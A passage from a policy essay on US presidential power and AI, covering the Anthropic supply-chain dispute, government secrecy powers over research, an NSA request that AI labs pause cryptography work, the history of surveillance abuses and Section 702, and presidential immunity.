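On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. The judges were probably right about the financial harm, but the designation also showed every other supplier what might happen if it disagreed publicly. In early March, groups representing companies such as Google and Apple had asked Trump to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026). After the September ruling, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warned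 that contractors now have less idea of what counts as a supply chain risk.

### How earlier refusals ended

Companies had refused government requests before, under presidents of both parties. Joseph Nacchio, who ran the telephone company Qwest, said that the National Security Agency asked it in February 2001 to join a surveillance programme he considered illegal, and that the agency withheld valuable contracts after he refused. A jury convicted him of insider trading in 2007, and he went to prison. He argued that the prosecution was connected to his refusal, but nobody has proved it, and the jury had evidence that he sold shares knowing the company was in trouble.

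Yahoo refused in 2007 to hand over users' communications without individual warrants. The Bush administration took it to the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance and threatened a fine of $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost, complied, and lost its appeal in 2008. The public didn't learn of Yahoo's role until 2013, so for five years its resistance couldn't help anyone else object.

Apple fared better when it refused a government order in 2016. Two weeks before the magistrate in New York turned the FBI down, the Obama administration got a magistrate in California to order Apple to write software to unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple publicly refused. The FBI dropped the case in March after paying outsiders to break into the phone, so no higher court ruled on whether the order was legal.

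In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Under this pressure, Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other companies, including Palantir, took over the work. The first Trump administration didn't punish Google. In February 2025 Google removed the weapons promise from its principles, and five months later it signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon.

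Apple's refusal was the most effective of these because iPhones accept only system software that Apple has approved, so nobody else could do what the FBI had asked for. The FBI could break into one phone by another method but couldn't get a tool from Apple for opening others. Drone analysis had many suppliers, and chatbots do too, so one company's refusal has less effect in those cases.

An agreement among all the leading labs to refuse certain uses would be much harder to get around. But competitors that agree not to sell to a customer risk an antitrust case, which the executive branch's Justice Department could bring. Employees may find it easier to act together. Staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, even though their employers were competing for the same work.

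A lab with a clear lead has more leverage. In April 2026, weeks after the bans, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually skilled at cybersecurity. According to news reports in Lin's record, the National Security Agency and NASA began using it around that time. Senior White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together.

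## Secrecy powers over AI research

A president with powerful AI gains more from it if other people don't know what it can do. American law gives the executive several narrow powers to make private research secret, but no general one. Most of these powers apply only after a company has done something, such as signing a government contract or sending technology abroad.

| Power | When it applies | Can a lab avoid it? |
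|---|---|---|
| Classification | The government owns, commissions or controls the information | Yes, by doing the work on its own |
| Atomic Energy Act | The information concerns nuclear weapons or their fuel | No |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Someone applies for a patent | Yes, by not applying |
| Export controls | Unpublished technology goes abroad or to a foreign citizen | Partly, because published material is mostly exempt |
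| State secrets privilege | A lawsuit might expose secrets | No, but it restricts evidence, not research |

### Classified and "born secret"

Presidents run the classification system mainly by executive order. Under Barack Obama's 2009 order, officials may classify information only if the government owns, controls, produced or commissioned it, and only if they can describe how its release would damage national security. A discovery that a lab makes with its own money on its own computers doesn't qualify, though officials could classify the government's analysis of it.

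A president could rewrite the order without asking Congress, and the new version would bind federal employees and contractors. Private researchers would be harder to restrict. The Espionage Act criminalizes some disclosures of defence information, but prosecutors who applied it to a mathematician's own theorem would face a serious First Amendment challenge.

Researchers can consent to give up much of this protection. Anyone who receives a security clearance signs an agreement not to reveal classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without the agency's review. The government had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book revealed nothing classified.

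Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing them or producing their fuel is "born secret", meaning it is secret as soon as it exists, without any official having to classify it. A physicist who worked out a bomb design alone could commit a crime by sharing it, and a design that came from an AI model would probably be born secret too.

No such rule covers AI in general. Congress wrote the nuclear rule in 1946, when the government controlled nearly all nuclear research and had few private scientists to silence. AI developed in universities and companies that published their work, and translation apps and weapons use much the same methods. A legal definition broad enough to cover the dangerous results would also cover a lot of ordinary computer science.

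Even the nuclear rule has never been fully tested in court. In March 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had pieced it together from unclassified sources and interviews. Six months later a local newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information, and the government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled. *The Progressive* then published the article.

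### Patents, exports and lawsuits

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if an agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks government secrecy, notes that this can happen even when a private inventor owns the idea entirely and had no government support. Some orders only forbid exports, while others amount to full classification.

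Secrecy orders last a year, but agencies can renew them indefinitely. The patent attorney Steve Hansen (2026) writes in *Your patent sucks* that the penalty for disobeying one is a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. He says inventors can appeal within the executive branch and seek compensation, but can't ask a judge to lift the order. One couple settled a compensation claim against the Air Force for $63,000 in 2015.

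The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* cites Patent Office figures showing that 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and lifted 40. Most of the new orders came from the Navy and the Air Force. The National Security Agency (NSA) asked for two, its first since at least 2020. None of the new orders applied to private inventors without government ties. For 2025, Hansen counts 18 orders against such inventors and 6,543 orders in effect overall. The Federation of American Scientists considers orders against private inventors constitutionally suspect because they restrain the speech of people who have no obligation to the government.

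This law poses little risk to a frontier lab, because the lab can keep a result as a trade secret or publish it without seeking a patent. A lab usually couldn't patent a purely mathematical discovery anyway.

Export rules can restrict what a lab shares with foreign colleagues, but they exempt most published material, including open-source encryption code. The government might therefore be able to stop a lab from emailing a result to a researcher in London but not from posting it publicly online. The Commerce Department could narrow the exemption, though an earlier attempt to require licenses for publishing code went badly in court.

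The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence in a lawsuit if its release could endanger national security. The head of a department must claim the privilege formally, and a judge decides whether to accept the claim, sometimes without seeing the evidence. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a case in which the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash sought the accident report. The justices accepted the Air Force's claim without reading the report. The families obtained it about fifty years after the crash. It described poor maintenance and contained no technical details of the secret equipment on board.

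The state secrets privilege can also protect companies. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit against Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary accused of arranging flights that took CIA prisoners to be tortured, because the case risked exposing secrets. If an AI lab secretly helped the government break the law, a court could dismiss the victims' lawsuits for the same reason.

### What happened to the cryptographers

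Cryptography, the mathematics of protecting information, is the best precedent for secrecy over private AI research. The NSA has tried to impose secrecy on cryptographers outside the government through persuasion, patent law and export law.

Persuasion worked best on a company, IBM. In 1974 its researchers were designing the cipher that became the national Data Encryption Standard when they discovered a powerful method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and strengthened the cipher against it. After talks with the NSA, and without a court order, IBM kept the method secret for some sixteen years, until two academics in Israel, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, rediscovered and published it around 1990.

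In July 1977 an NSA employee, J. A. Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at its conferences might violate arms export rules. Stanford's lawyer thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student, so Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, presented his students' work himself. Nobody prosecuted him. In 1978 the Justice Department advised that applying the export rules to such research was unconstitutional.

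That year the Patent Office also imposed secrecy orders on two encryption devices, one invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, and the other by a group in Seattle. The inventors protested publicly, and the government lifted both orders within months. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials proposed, with the NSA's support, that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. Some did, but the NSA could only ask for changes, and the practice faded.

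The government tried export law again in 1992, when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program. Officials told him it was a munition and needed a licence. He sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before the speech takes place. The judges objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that applicants could not get prompt review by a court. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its rules before they could decide. Bernstein therefore won in practice, but the case set no binding precedent.

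AI labs are more like IBM than like Bernstein. There are only a few of them, they want government business, and they already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons.

### The NSA's request to the AI labs

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its model had helped to find. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

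The labs handled later discoveries differently. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The labs hadn't broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times account of 3 December summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Two people told Reuters that Google had also paused, and one of them said Anthropic had done so in October (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). VandeHei found it unclear whether every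 lab had complied.

On 2 December the NSA and two other government offices publicly urged a faster move to encryption that can also withstand quantum computers. They said that recent advances did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) jointly stated that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. The companies had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

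The statement defends this kind of testing as best practice and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. It doesn't mention a pause. OpenAI's Sam Altman was more accommodating the next day, saying on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees the results.

The NSA may want more than a pause. According to the same Reuters sources, it has sent the companies proposals that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what customers can do with the models, and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

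VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the government's handling of encryption was smart. He doesn't name the models or any legal authority for rejecting them.

### How secrecy could concentrate power

The first-look proposal would bring a president close to the exclusive access that Forethought worries about. Replacing encryption takes years. OpenAI and Anthropic aim to switch their systems by mid-2027, and the federal government has set itself a deadline of 2030. Until an organisation such as a bank, foreign ministry or opposition party has switched, anyone who could exploit a weakness in its old encryption might read its messages. The December warning is evidence against a plan to exploit such a weakness,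 because an agency that hoped to do so for years would have little reason to hurry everyone into replacing vulnerable systems.

A clearance requirement would also let the executive choose the researchers. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally defer to the executive on who gets a clearance. The government revoked J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954, under Eisenhower, partly because he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Biden administration voided that decision in 2022. A clearance requirement could shut out foreign cryptographers altogether. One of the Reuters sources said that some might lose the right to read their own work if it were classified.

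Secret reviews of unreleased models could hide what AI can do from the people who are supposed to restrain the president. Legislators would judge the technology by the products on sale, while the White House knew about stronger unreleased models. Rozenshtein points out that Congress depends on the executive for the information it needs for oversight. An informal request is even harder to oversee than a classified programme, because there may be no contract for an auditor to examine or order for a judge to review.

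### The case for keeping some findings secret

Some discoveries are dangerous. If a lab published a practical way to break the encryption that banks use, criminals would have it on the same day as the banks. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, but a weakness in a widely used cipher affects millions of systems that no single company controls. Intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the labs' unfinished work, according to VandeHei, who thinks no other federal agency has the expertise to test the top models and deal with an encryption crisis.

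The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans couldn't. The NSA has also failed to keep one of its own secrets. It reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before hackers obtained its tool for exploiting the flaw and leaked it. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used the tool to spread and disrupted hospitals across England.

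These objections are weaker against a short delay that gives defenders time to act than against an open-ended pause. Neither danger justifies keeping the rules themselves secret. Congress needs to know about the policy to judge it, and criminals can't break a cipher by learning that the NSA reviews AI models or has asked three companies to stop work.

### What an unwilling lab could refuse

Nobody has publicly identified a law that required the labs to pause. If a lab had refused, officials could have tried the Defense Production Act's power to demand information, which might support the first look as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act. The Commerce Department could also have used its export controls on codebreaking technology to make it hard for a lab's foreign employees to take part. But no statute clearly lets a president order a company to stop studying mathematics on its own computers.

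The government would be in a stronger position if a lab were about to publish. It could ask a judge for an injunction, as it did against *The Progressive* and, in 1971, against newspapers that were printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers, six to three, because the government hadn't justified such a restraint. The government could far more easily justify suppressing a working attack on the world's banking systems than a history, so the lab could well lose.

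Refusing the request would also carry risks that don't depend on secrecy law. Anthropic was still fighting its supply chain designation in the D.C. Circuit when it reportedly paused. There is no evidence that this influenced the company, which had its own good reasons to be careful with what it had found. But a lab that agrees to a request has no reason to challenge it in court, and outsiders can't challenge one they don't know about. The public learned of this request from anonymous sources, roughly two months after Anthropic's pause reportedly began.

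## The record of surveillance abuse

The NSA's proposal to see the labs' findings first worries more people because of the agency's history. Since 1945 the NSA and the FBI have repeatedly spied on Americans without legal authority, under presidents of both parties. These cases are the best evidence for the argument's fourth premise, that past presidents have misused powers of this kind.

### Telegrams, protesters and Martin Luther King

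During the Second World War, military censors read international telegrams. In August 1945, under Harry Truman, Army intelligence asked the three main telegraph companies to keep supplying copies in peacetime. The NSA inherited this programme, SHAMROCK, in 1952. No judge had approved it. Truman's defence secretaries reassured the companies in 1947 and 1949. Later presidents may never have heard of the programme. In the early 1960s the companies began supplying magnetic tape instead of paper, so the NSA could search the messages by computer. By the early 1970s its analysts were examining about 150,000 telegrams a month.

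COINTELPRO began in 1956, under Dwight Eisenhower, as an FBI campaign to disrupt the Communist Party. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, later extended it to the Ku Klux Klan, Black organisations and the student left. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people fired and spread rumours that loyal members of these groups were informers. The Church Committee counted 2,370 such actions that FBI headquarters had approved.

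Hoover's main target was Martin Luther King Jr. Robert Kennedy, attorney general under his brother John, approved wiretaps on King in October 1963 because he worried about a King adviser's past links to the Communist Party. Hoover's agents went further and hid microphones in King's hotel rooms. In November 1964 the FBI mailed King a recording and an anonymous letter, which he took as a suggestion that he kill himself. At the Democratic convention in August 1964, FBI agents tapped King's hotel phone and passed political information to President Lyndon Johnson's aides.

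In 1967 Lyndon Johnson's officials suspected that foreign governments were behind the antiwar protests, and agencies began giving the NSA the names of Americans whose international calls and telegrams they wanted. This programme, MINARET, continued under Richard Nixon and covered about 1,650 Americans. Most of the names stayed secret until 2013, when the government declassified an NSA history showing that they included Martin Luther King Jr., Muhammad Ali and Senator Frank Church, who later led the investigation into the NSA.

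Officials stopped some of the abuses Nixon wanted. In July 1970 he approved a plan, drafted by his aide Tom Huston, to burgle domestic radicals and open their mail. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover objected, largely because he feared the bureau would get caught, and Nixon withdrew the plan within days. In 1972 the IRS commissioner refused to investigate several hundred opponents on a White House list.

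COINTELPRO ended because activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and mailed its files to newspapers. Hoover closed the programme the next month. In December 1974 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had spied on Americans at home, and the Senate set up the Church Committee a few weeks later. The committee's hearings exposed SHAMROCK and MINARET.

In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents need a warrant to wiretap domestic groups. In 1976 the Justice Department issued guidelines on when the FBI could investigate political groups. In 1978 Jimmy Carter signed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which set up a secret court to approve wiretaps on suspected spies and terrorists.

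### Wiretaps without warrants, and everyone's phone records

In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to bypass the FISA court. The agency intercepted calls and emails between the United States and other countries when it suspected a link to al-Qaeda, and it collected Americans' phone and email records in bulk. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify the programme as legal. Bush renewed it anyway, but changed it after Comey and the FBI's director prepared to resign.

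The New York Times held its story on the NSA's wiretapping for a year at the White House's request and published it in December 2005. One of its sources was Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer. A federal judge ruled the wiretapping illegal in 2006, but an appeals court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the NSA had listened to them. In 2008 Congress legalised much of the programme through Section 702, a new part of FISA, and protected the phone companies from lawsuits. Barack Obama, then a senator, voted for the law.

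From 2006 the FISA court approved the NSA's bulk collection of phone records under the Patriot Act, accepting that nearly every American's call records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations. USA Today reported on the collection that year, but the government wouldn't confirm it. Obama kept the programme as president. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about it but couldn't legally say so, asked the director of national intelligence whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. The director answered "No, sir". Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a court order for the records.

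In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the Patriot Act had never authorised the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and Congress ended the programme. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a government watchdog that has since lost most of its members, had found no case in which the records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A narrower replacement cost about $100 million over four years and produced almost no new information, and the NSA dropped it in 2019.

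### Searching Section 702 data for Americans

Section 702 lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without an individual court order for each target. The FISA court approves the general procedures once a year. Americans' messages with those foreigners also end up in the database, and FBI, CIA and NSA staff can search it for an American's name or email address without a warrant. The government argues that a search adds no new data because the agencies have already collected the messages lawfully.

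In May 2023 the government released a FISA court opinion documenting 278,000 improper searches by the FBI. According to McBrien (2023), agents had looked up crime victims, January 6 suspects, people arrested at protests after the police killing of George Floyd, and 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. Officials replied that the FBI had made significant changes since the court wrote the opinion in April 2022. In 2024 Congress turned many of those changes into law. Agents must now record a reason for each search and get approval, and the Justice Department must audit the searches.

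The official count of FBI searches for Americans then fell steeply. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, gives 119,383 for 2022. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) gives 57,094 for 2023, 5,518 for 2024 and 7,413 for 2025. More than half of the 2025 searches concerned people the FBI was investigating. The FBI receives data on only about 3 per cent of the foreign targets. The number of targets rose from 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025.

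The FBI's totals leave some searches out. In August 2024 the Justice Department discovered that FBI agents had a "filtering" tool that found Americans' messages without counting, logging or auditing the searches. It reported shutting the tool down in early 2025. *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from the Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, cites news reports that the FISA court then found the FBI, NSA and CIA using similar tools. If those reports are right, the 2025 figures for all three agencies are incomplete. The Brennan Center's Liza Goitein (2026) told Congress that the number of searches and violations under the first tool remains unknown.

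The court issued that second opinion on 17 March 2026, and the government still hasn't published it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat asked for its release by 15 May. Wyden (2026) wrote to other senators that the opinion describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights and that the administration had refused to release it. Laperruque (2026) argues in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that withholding it breaks the law, and the privacy group EPIC has sued to obtain it. Courts often take months to release such opinions, but Congress has been debating whether to renew the surveillance law without most of the public knowing what the court found.

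AI could make these totals less informative even if every agency follows the rules. The official count is based on the search terms that agents use to look up Americans. A model that read the whole database and reported anything suspicious might never use a search term for an American.

### What kept the programmes in check

| Programme | Presidents | Began | Public learned | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
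| SHAMROCK | Truman to Ford | 1945 | 1975 | Senate investigators and the press |
| COINTELPRO | Eisenhower to Nixon | 1956 | 1971 | Burglars stole FBI files |
| MINARET | Johnson, Nixon | 1967 | 1975 | Senate investigators |
| Warrantless wiretapping | G. W. Bush | 2001 | 2005 | Officials talked to the New York Times |
| Bulk phone records | G. W. Bush, Obama | 2001 | 2006, confirmed 2013 | Press reports, then Snowden |

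The main limit on the early programmes was staff. The NSA could copy millions of telegrams, but people had to read the ones its computers picked out, and the FBI needed a team of agents to follow one civil rights leader. Storage and computing later became cheap enough to collect everyone's phone records, but those records showed only who had called whom, and understanding what people said still took human readers. AI is now reducing the number of people needed. According to Rozenshtein, 20 people using AI in Project Maven do work that used to take 2,000.

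Leaks limited how long programmes lasted, and one programme that had stopped being useful ended because of its cost. Courts mostly acted late. The 1972 warrant ruling limited Nixon, but later plaintiffs had to prove that the NSA had spied on them, which secrecy made nearly impossible. The Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 for that reason in February 2013, by five votes to four. The lawsuit that defeated the phone records programme relied on Snowden's leak, which came four months after that decision.

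### The price of reading everyone's messages

A rough calculation shows how far AI could remove the staffing limit. Suppose an agency had a small language model read everything every American wrote in a day and give each person a score with a one-line reason. Model providers charge by the token, a chunk of text averaging about three quarters of a word.

| Item | Assumption |
|---|---|
| People | 340 million |
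| Text per person per day | 50 messages of 30 words, or 2,000 tokens |
| Instructions to the model | 500 tokens per person |
| Score and reason | 100 tokens per person |
| Price per million tokens | 10 cents to read, 40 cents to write |

The model would read 850 billion tokens a day for $85,000 and write 34 billion for $13,600, a total of $98,600 a day, or about $36 million a year. These are Google's 2025 prices for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, and the total changes in proportion to them. If both the amount of text and the price were ten times higher, the total would be $3.6 billion a year, less than 4 per cent of what the United States spends on intelligence.

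In 1989, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informants in a country of 16.4 million, or one employee for every 180 people. The same ratio in the United States would require 1.9 million employees, who would cost about $190 billion a year at $100,000 each, some five thousand times as much as the model. That would still be too few people to read every American's messages. At 250 words a minute, a person would need six minutes to read one American's daily messages, so reading them all would take more than four million people working eight hours every day.

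The comparison makes AI look more capable than it is, because Stasi officers also recruited informants, searched homes and interrogated people, most of which software can't do. The model would also make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, it would produce 340,000 false alarms a day. A model fifty times as expensive could recheck them for about $5,000 a day, but somebody would still have to decide what to do about the remaining names.

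Getting the messages would be harder than reading them. Intercepting Americans' messages without a warrant is a crime, and many people use services such as Signal and WhatsApp, which encrypt messages so that the company can't read them. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) notes that such companies can hand over messages only as scrambled text, though they may still hold account details and connection records. Ordinary text messages, most email and many cloud backups are easier to get. So are conversations with chatbots, where many people discuss things they would not put in an email.

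A president could abuse surveillance by reading the messages of only a few thousand journalists, donors and congressional staff, which would cost a few hundred dollars a year.

### Surveillance law in December 2026

Surveillance under Section 702 has continued even though the authority has expired. It was originally due to expire on 20 April, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026), which argues that the authority has saved lives. Congress postponed the expiry to 12 June and then let the authority lapse. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Democrats opposed an extension after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies.

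Existing court orders under Section 702 of FISA stay in force until they expire, even if the law ends first. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), companies must keep obeying directives until the directives expire, and the FISA court can hold them in contempt if they don't. The court's latest approval runs until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

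The executive may be able to fill the gap by authorising surveillance itself. On 6 June two senior Republican senators asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have officials draft an executive order to do so, "if necessary". Bush did something similar in 2001, relying on his own authority rather than the FISA court. An order limited to foreigners abroad would have a better legal basis than his wiretaps inside the United States, but it could still collect Americans' messages, and no judge would have to approve it.

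Congress may restore Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act before Democrats take control in January. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees want to act before then. Senator Ron Wyden wants a warrant requirement for searches about Americans and says he has never felt so close to real reform. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Supporters have serious reasons for renewal, including a warning from the Joint Chiefs of Staff that losing the law would put American forces at greater risk, quoted in *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (Senate Republican Leader, 2026).

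Agencies can also buy data that they would need a warrant to demand. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's location history. Government lawyers have maintained that the ruling doesn't apply to data that anyone can buy. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2026), Wyden said that FBI Director Kash Patel had confirmed that the bureau buys Americans' location data, and that immigration agencies and the Pentagon can do so too. In 2023, under Joe Biden, the inspector general of Homeland Security had already found that three of its agencies had bought such data without following privacy rules. The House voted in 2024 to require a warrant for these purchases, but the Senate never took up the bill. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance partly because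 agencies can buy such data without a warrant.

After Watergate, Congress passed the Privacy Act of 1974 to limit how agencies use personal records and share them with one another. In March 2025, Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records. That June, the Supreme Court allowed Department of Government Efficiency staff to access Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. In August, the Internal Revenue Service gave immigration officials the addresses of about 47,000 of the more than one million people they had asked about. A federal judge suspended the arrangement in November.

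In the 1960s members of Congress blocked a plan by President Johnson's budget officials for a national data centre, and in 2003 Congress cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search Americans' records for signs of terrorism. Parts of the Pentagon project reportedly continued at the NSA under other names.

Immigration enforcement already combines merged data, purchased data and AI. The Palantir tools suggest whom to arrest, and the 2024 law lets agencies search Section 702 data to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States. In spring 2025 the government set out to deport foreign students and academics over pro-Palestinian activism. A Homeland Security official later testified that analysts went through a list of about 5,000 people, taken largely from an activist website, and wrote reports on 100 to 200 of them. In September 2025 a federal judge in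 Boston ruled that the campaign violated the First Amendment. With a language model, the department could have drafted reports on all 5,000 people in an afternoon, months before the public heard at trial how the analysts had worked.

### From past abuses to future ones

Much of this history supports the sceptics. The press, Congress or the courts eventually exposed every programme described here, and nearly all of them ended or changed. None of them kept a president in office, and Nixon, who went furthest in using the state against his rivals, had to resign. The FBI's improper Section 702 searches came to light without a leaker, because Justice Department auditors reported violations to the surveillance court and the government published the court's opinion. PCLOB staff also credit the 2024 law with bringing outside lawyers into the annual reviews, where the court had usually heard only from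 the government.

But exposing these abuses took between four and thirty years, longer than a presidential term in every case except warrantless wiretapping, which newspapers reported in Bush's second term. Reform sometimes legalised the practice, as in 2008. Much of the exposure depended on insiders who acted on conscience, such as Tamm and Snowden, and on officials who refused to go along, such as Comey. A programme that needed only a handful of engineers would have fewer people in a position to expose it or refuse.

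Auditors could do some of what insiders did, but only if they knew which systems existed. The Justice Department closely oversaw the FBI's searches, but it took months to learn about the first filtering tool, even though the tool belonged to one of the department's own agencies.

Nobody can count the abuses that never came out. The known cases all left documents, tapes or witnesses that somebody eventually found. The names on the MINARET list, which included Martin Luther King and Frank Church, stayed secret for about forty years after the programme ended, and both men were dead by the time they were released.

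## Presidential immunity, pardons and watchdogs inside the government

Even when an abuse comes to light, the president who ordered it may never face a criminal charge. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that former presidents have complete protection from prosecution for some official acts, strong protection for the rest, and none for unofficial acts. The case arose from Trump's efforts to overturn the 2020 election, for which a federal grand jury indicted him on four counts in August 2023.

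| Kind of act | Protection | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Core powers, which belong to the president alone | Absolute | Pardoning people, dismissing senior officials, recognising foreign governments, directing federal investigations and prosecutions |
| Other official acts | At least presumptive | Discussing the vice president's duties with him |
| Unofficial acts | None | Acting as a private person and, in some cases, as a candidate |

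Prosecutors can overcome the presumption only by showing that a charge would create no danger of intruding on the executive branch's powers or work. The Court did not decide whether this group of acts should have absolute protection instead.

Two further rules widen the immunity. An act counts as official unless it is plainly beyond the president's authority, and judges deciding this may not consider his motives or treat an act as unofficial merely because it allegedly broke the law. Prosecutors who charge a president with a private crime can't support the case with testimony or private records that probe his immune official acts. If he sold a pardon, they could show from public records that he granted it and prove what he demanded in return, but they couldn't use his conversations with advisers about why he granted it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the rest of the opinion but not this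 limit on evidence, because she thought a jury in a bribery case must hear about both the official act and what was exchanged for it.

The Court then applied its test to some of the charges. Trump had absolute immunity for pressing Justice Department officials to investigate election fraud, even if the investigations were shams. He had presumptive immunity for pressing Vice President Mike Pence over the count of electoral votes. The justices sent the rest back to the trial judge, including those about the false slates of electors and his speech on 6 January 2021. Before she could rule on them, Trump won the 2024 election and the Justice Department, which doesn't prosecute sitting presidents, dropped the case. The boundary between official and private acts is therefore still largely unknown.

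### Why the justices disagreed

Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution's drafters wanted an energetic president, and that a president who feared prison would hesitate over hard decisions. In *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), the Court had already barred lawsuits for damages over a president's official acts, and Roberts reasoned that a criminal trial is a much greater threat than a lawsuit. He also feared that each new president would prosecute the last one, because a broad conspiracy law would let a prosecutor charge almost any former president with failing to enforce the laws on drugs, guns or immigration.

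Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that the Constitution gives members of Congress a limited immunity and presidents none, and that it allows officials to be tried after Congress has removed them. She also argued that Gerald Ford's pardon of Richard Nixon made sense only if Nixon could otherwise have been prosecuted. She thought *Fitzgerald* supported her side because all nine justices in that case had distinguished private lawsuits from criminal prosecutions. Anyone can sue a president, but a prosecutor has to persuade a grand jury and then prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

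Sotomayor concluded that a president would be immune for ordering Navy commandos to assassinate a rival, organising a military coup or selling a pardon. Roberts dismissed such examples as "extreme hypotheticals". Apart from a footnote on bribery, he didn't explain how a prosecutor could win any of these cases.

Neither side could show how much the threat of prosecution had mattered before. No prosecutor had charged a former president in more than two centuries, so the threat had evidently not paralysed the presidency. It is harder to tell whether it had stopped any crimes. Nixon obstructed the Watergate investigation despite knowing the risk.

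### Three cases with AI

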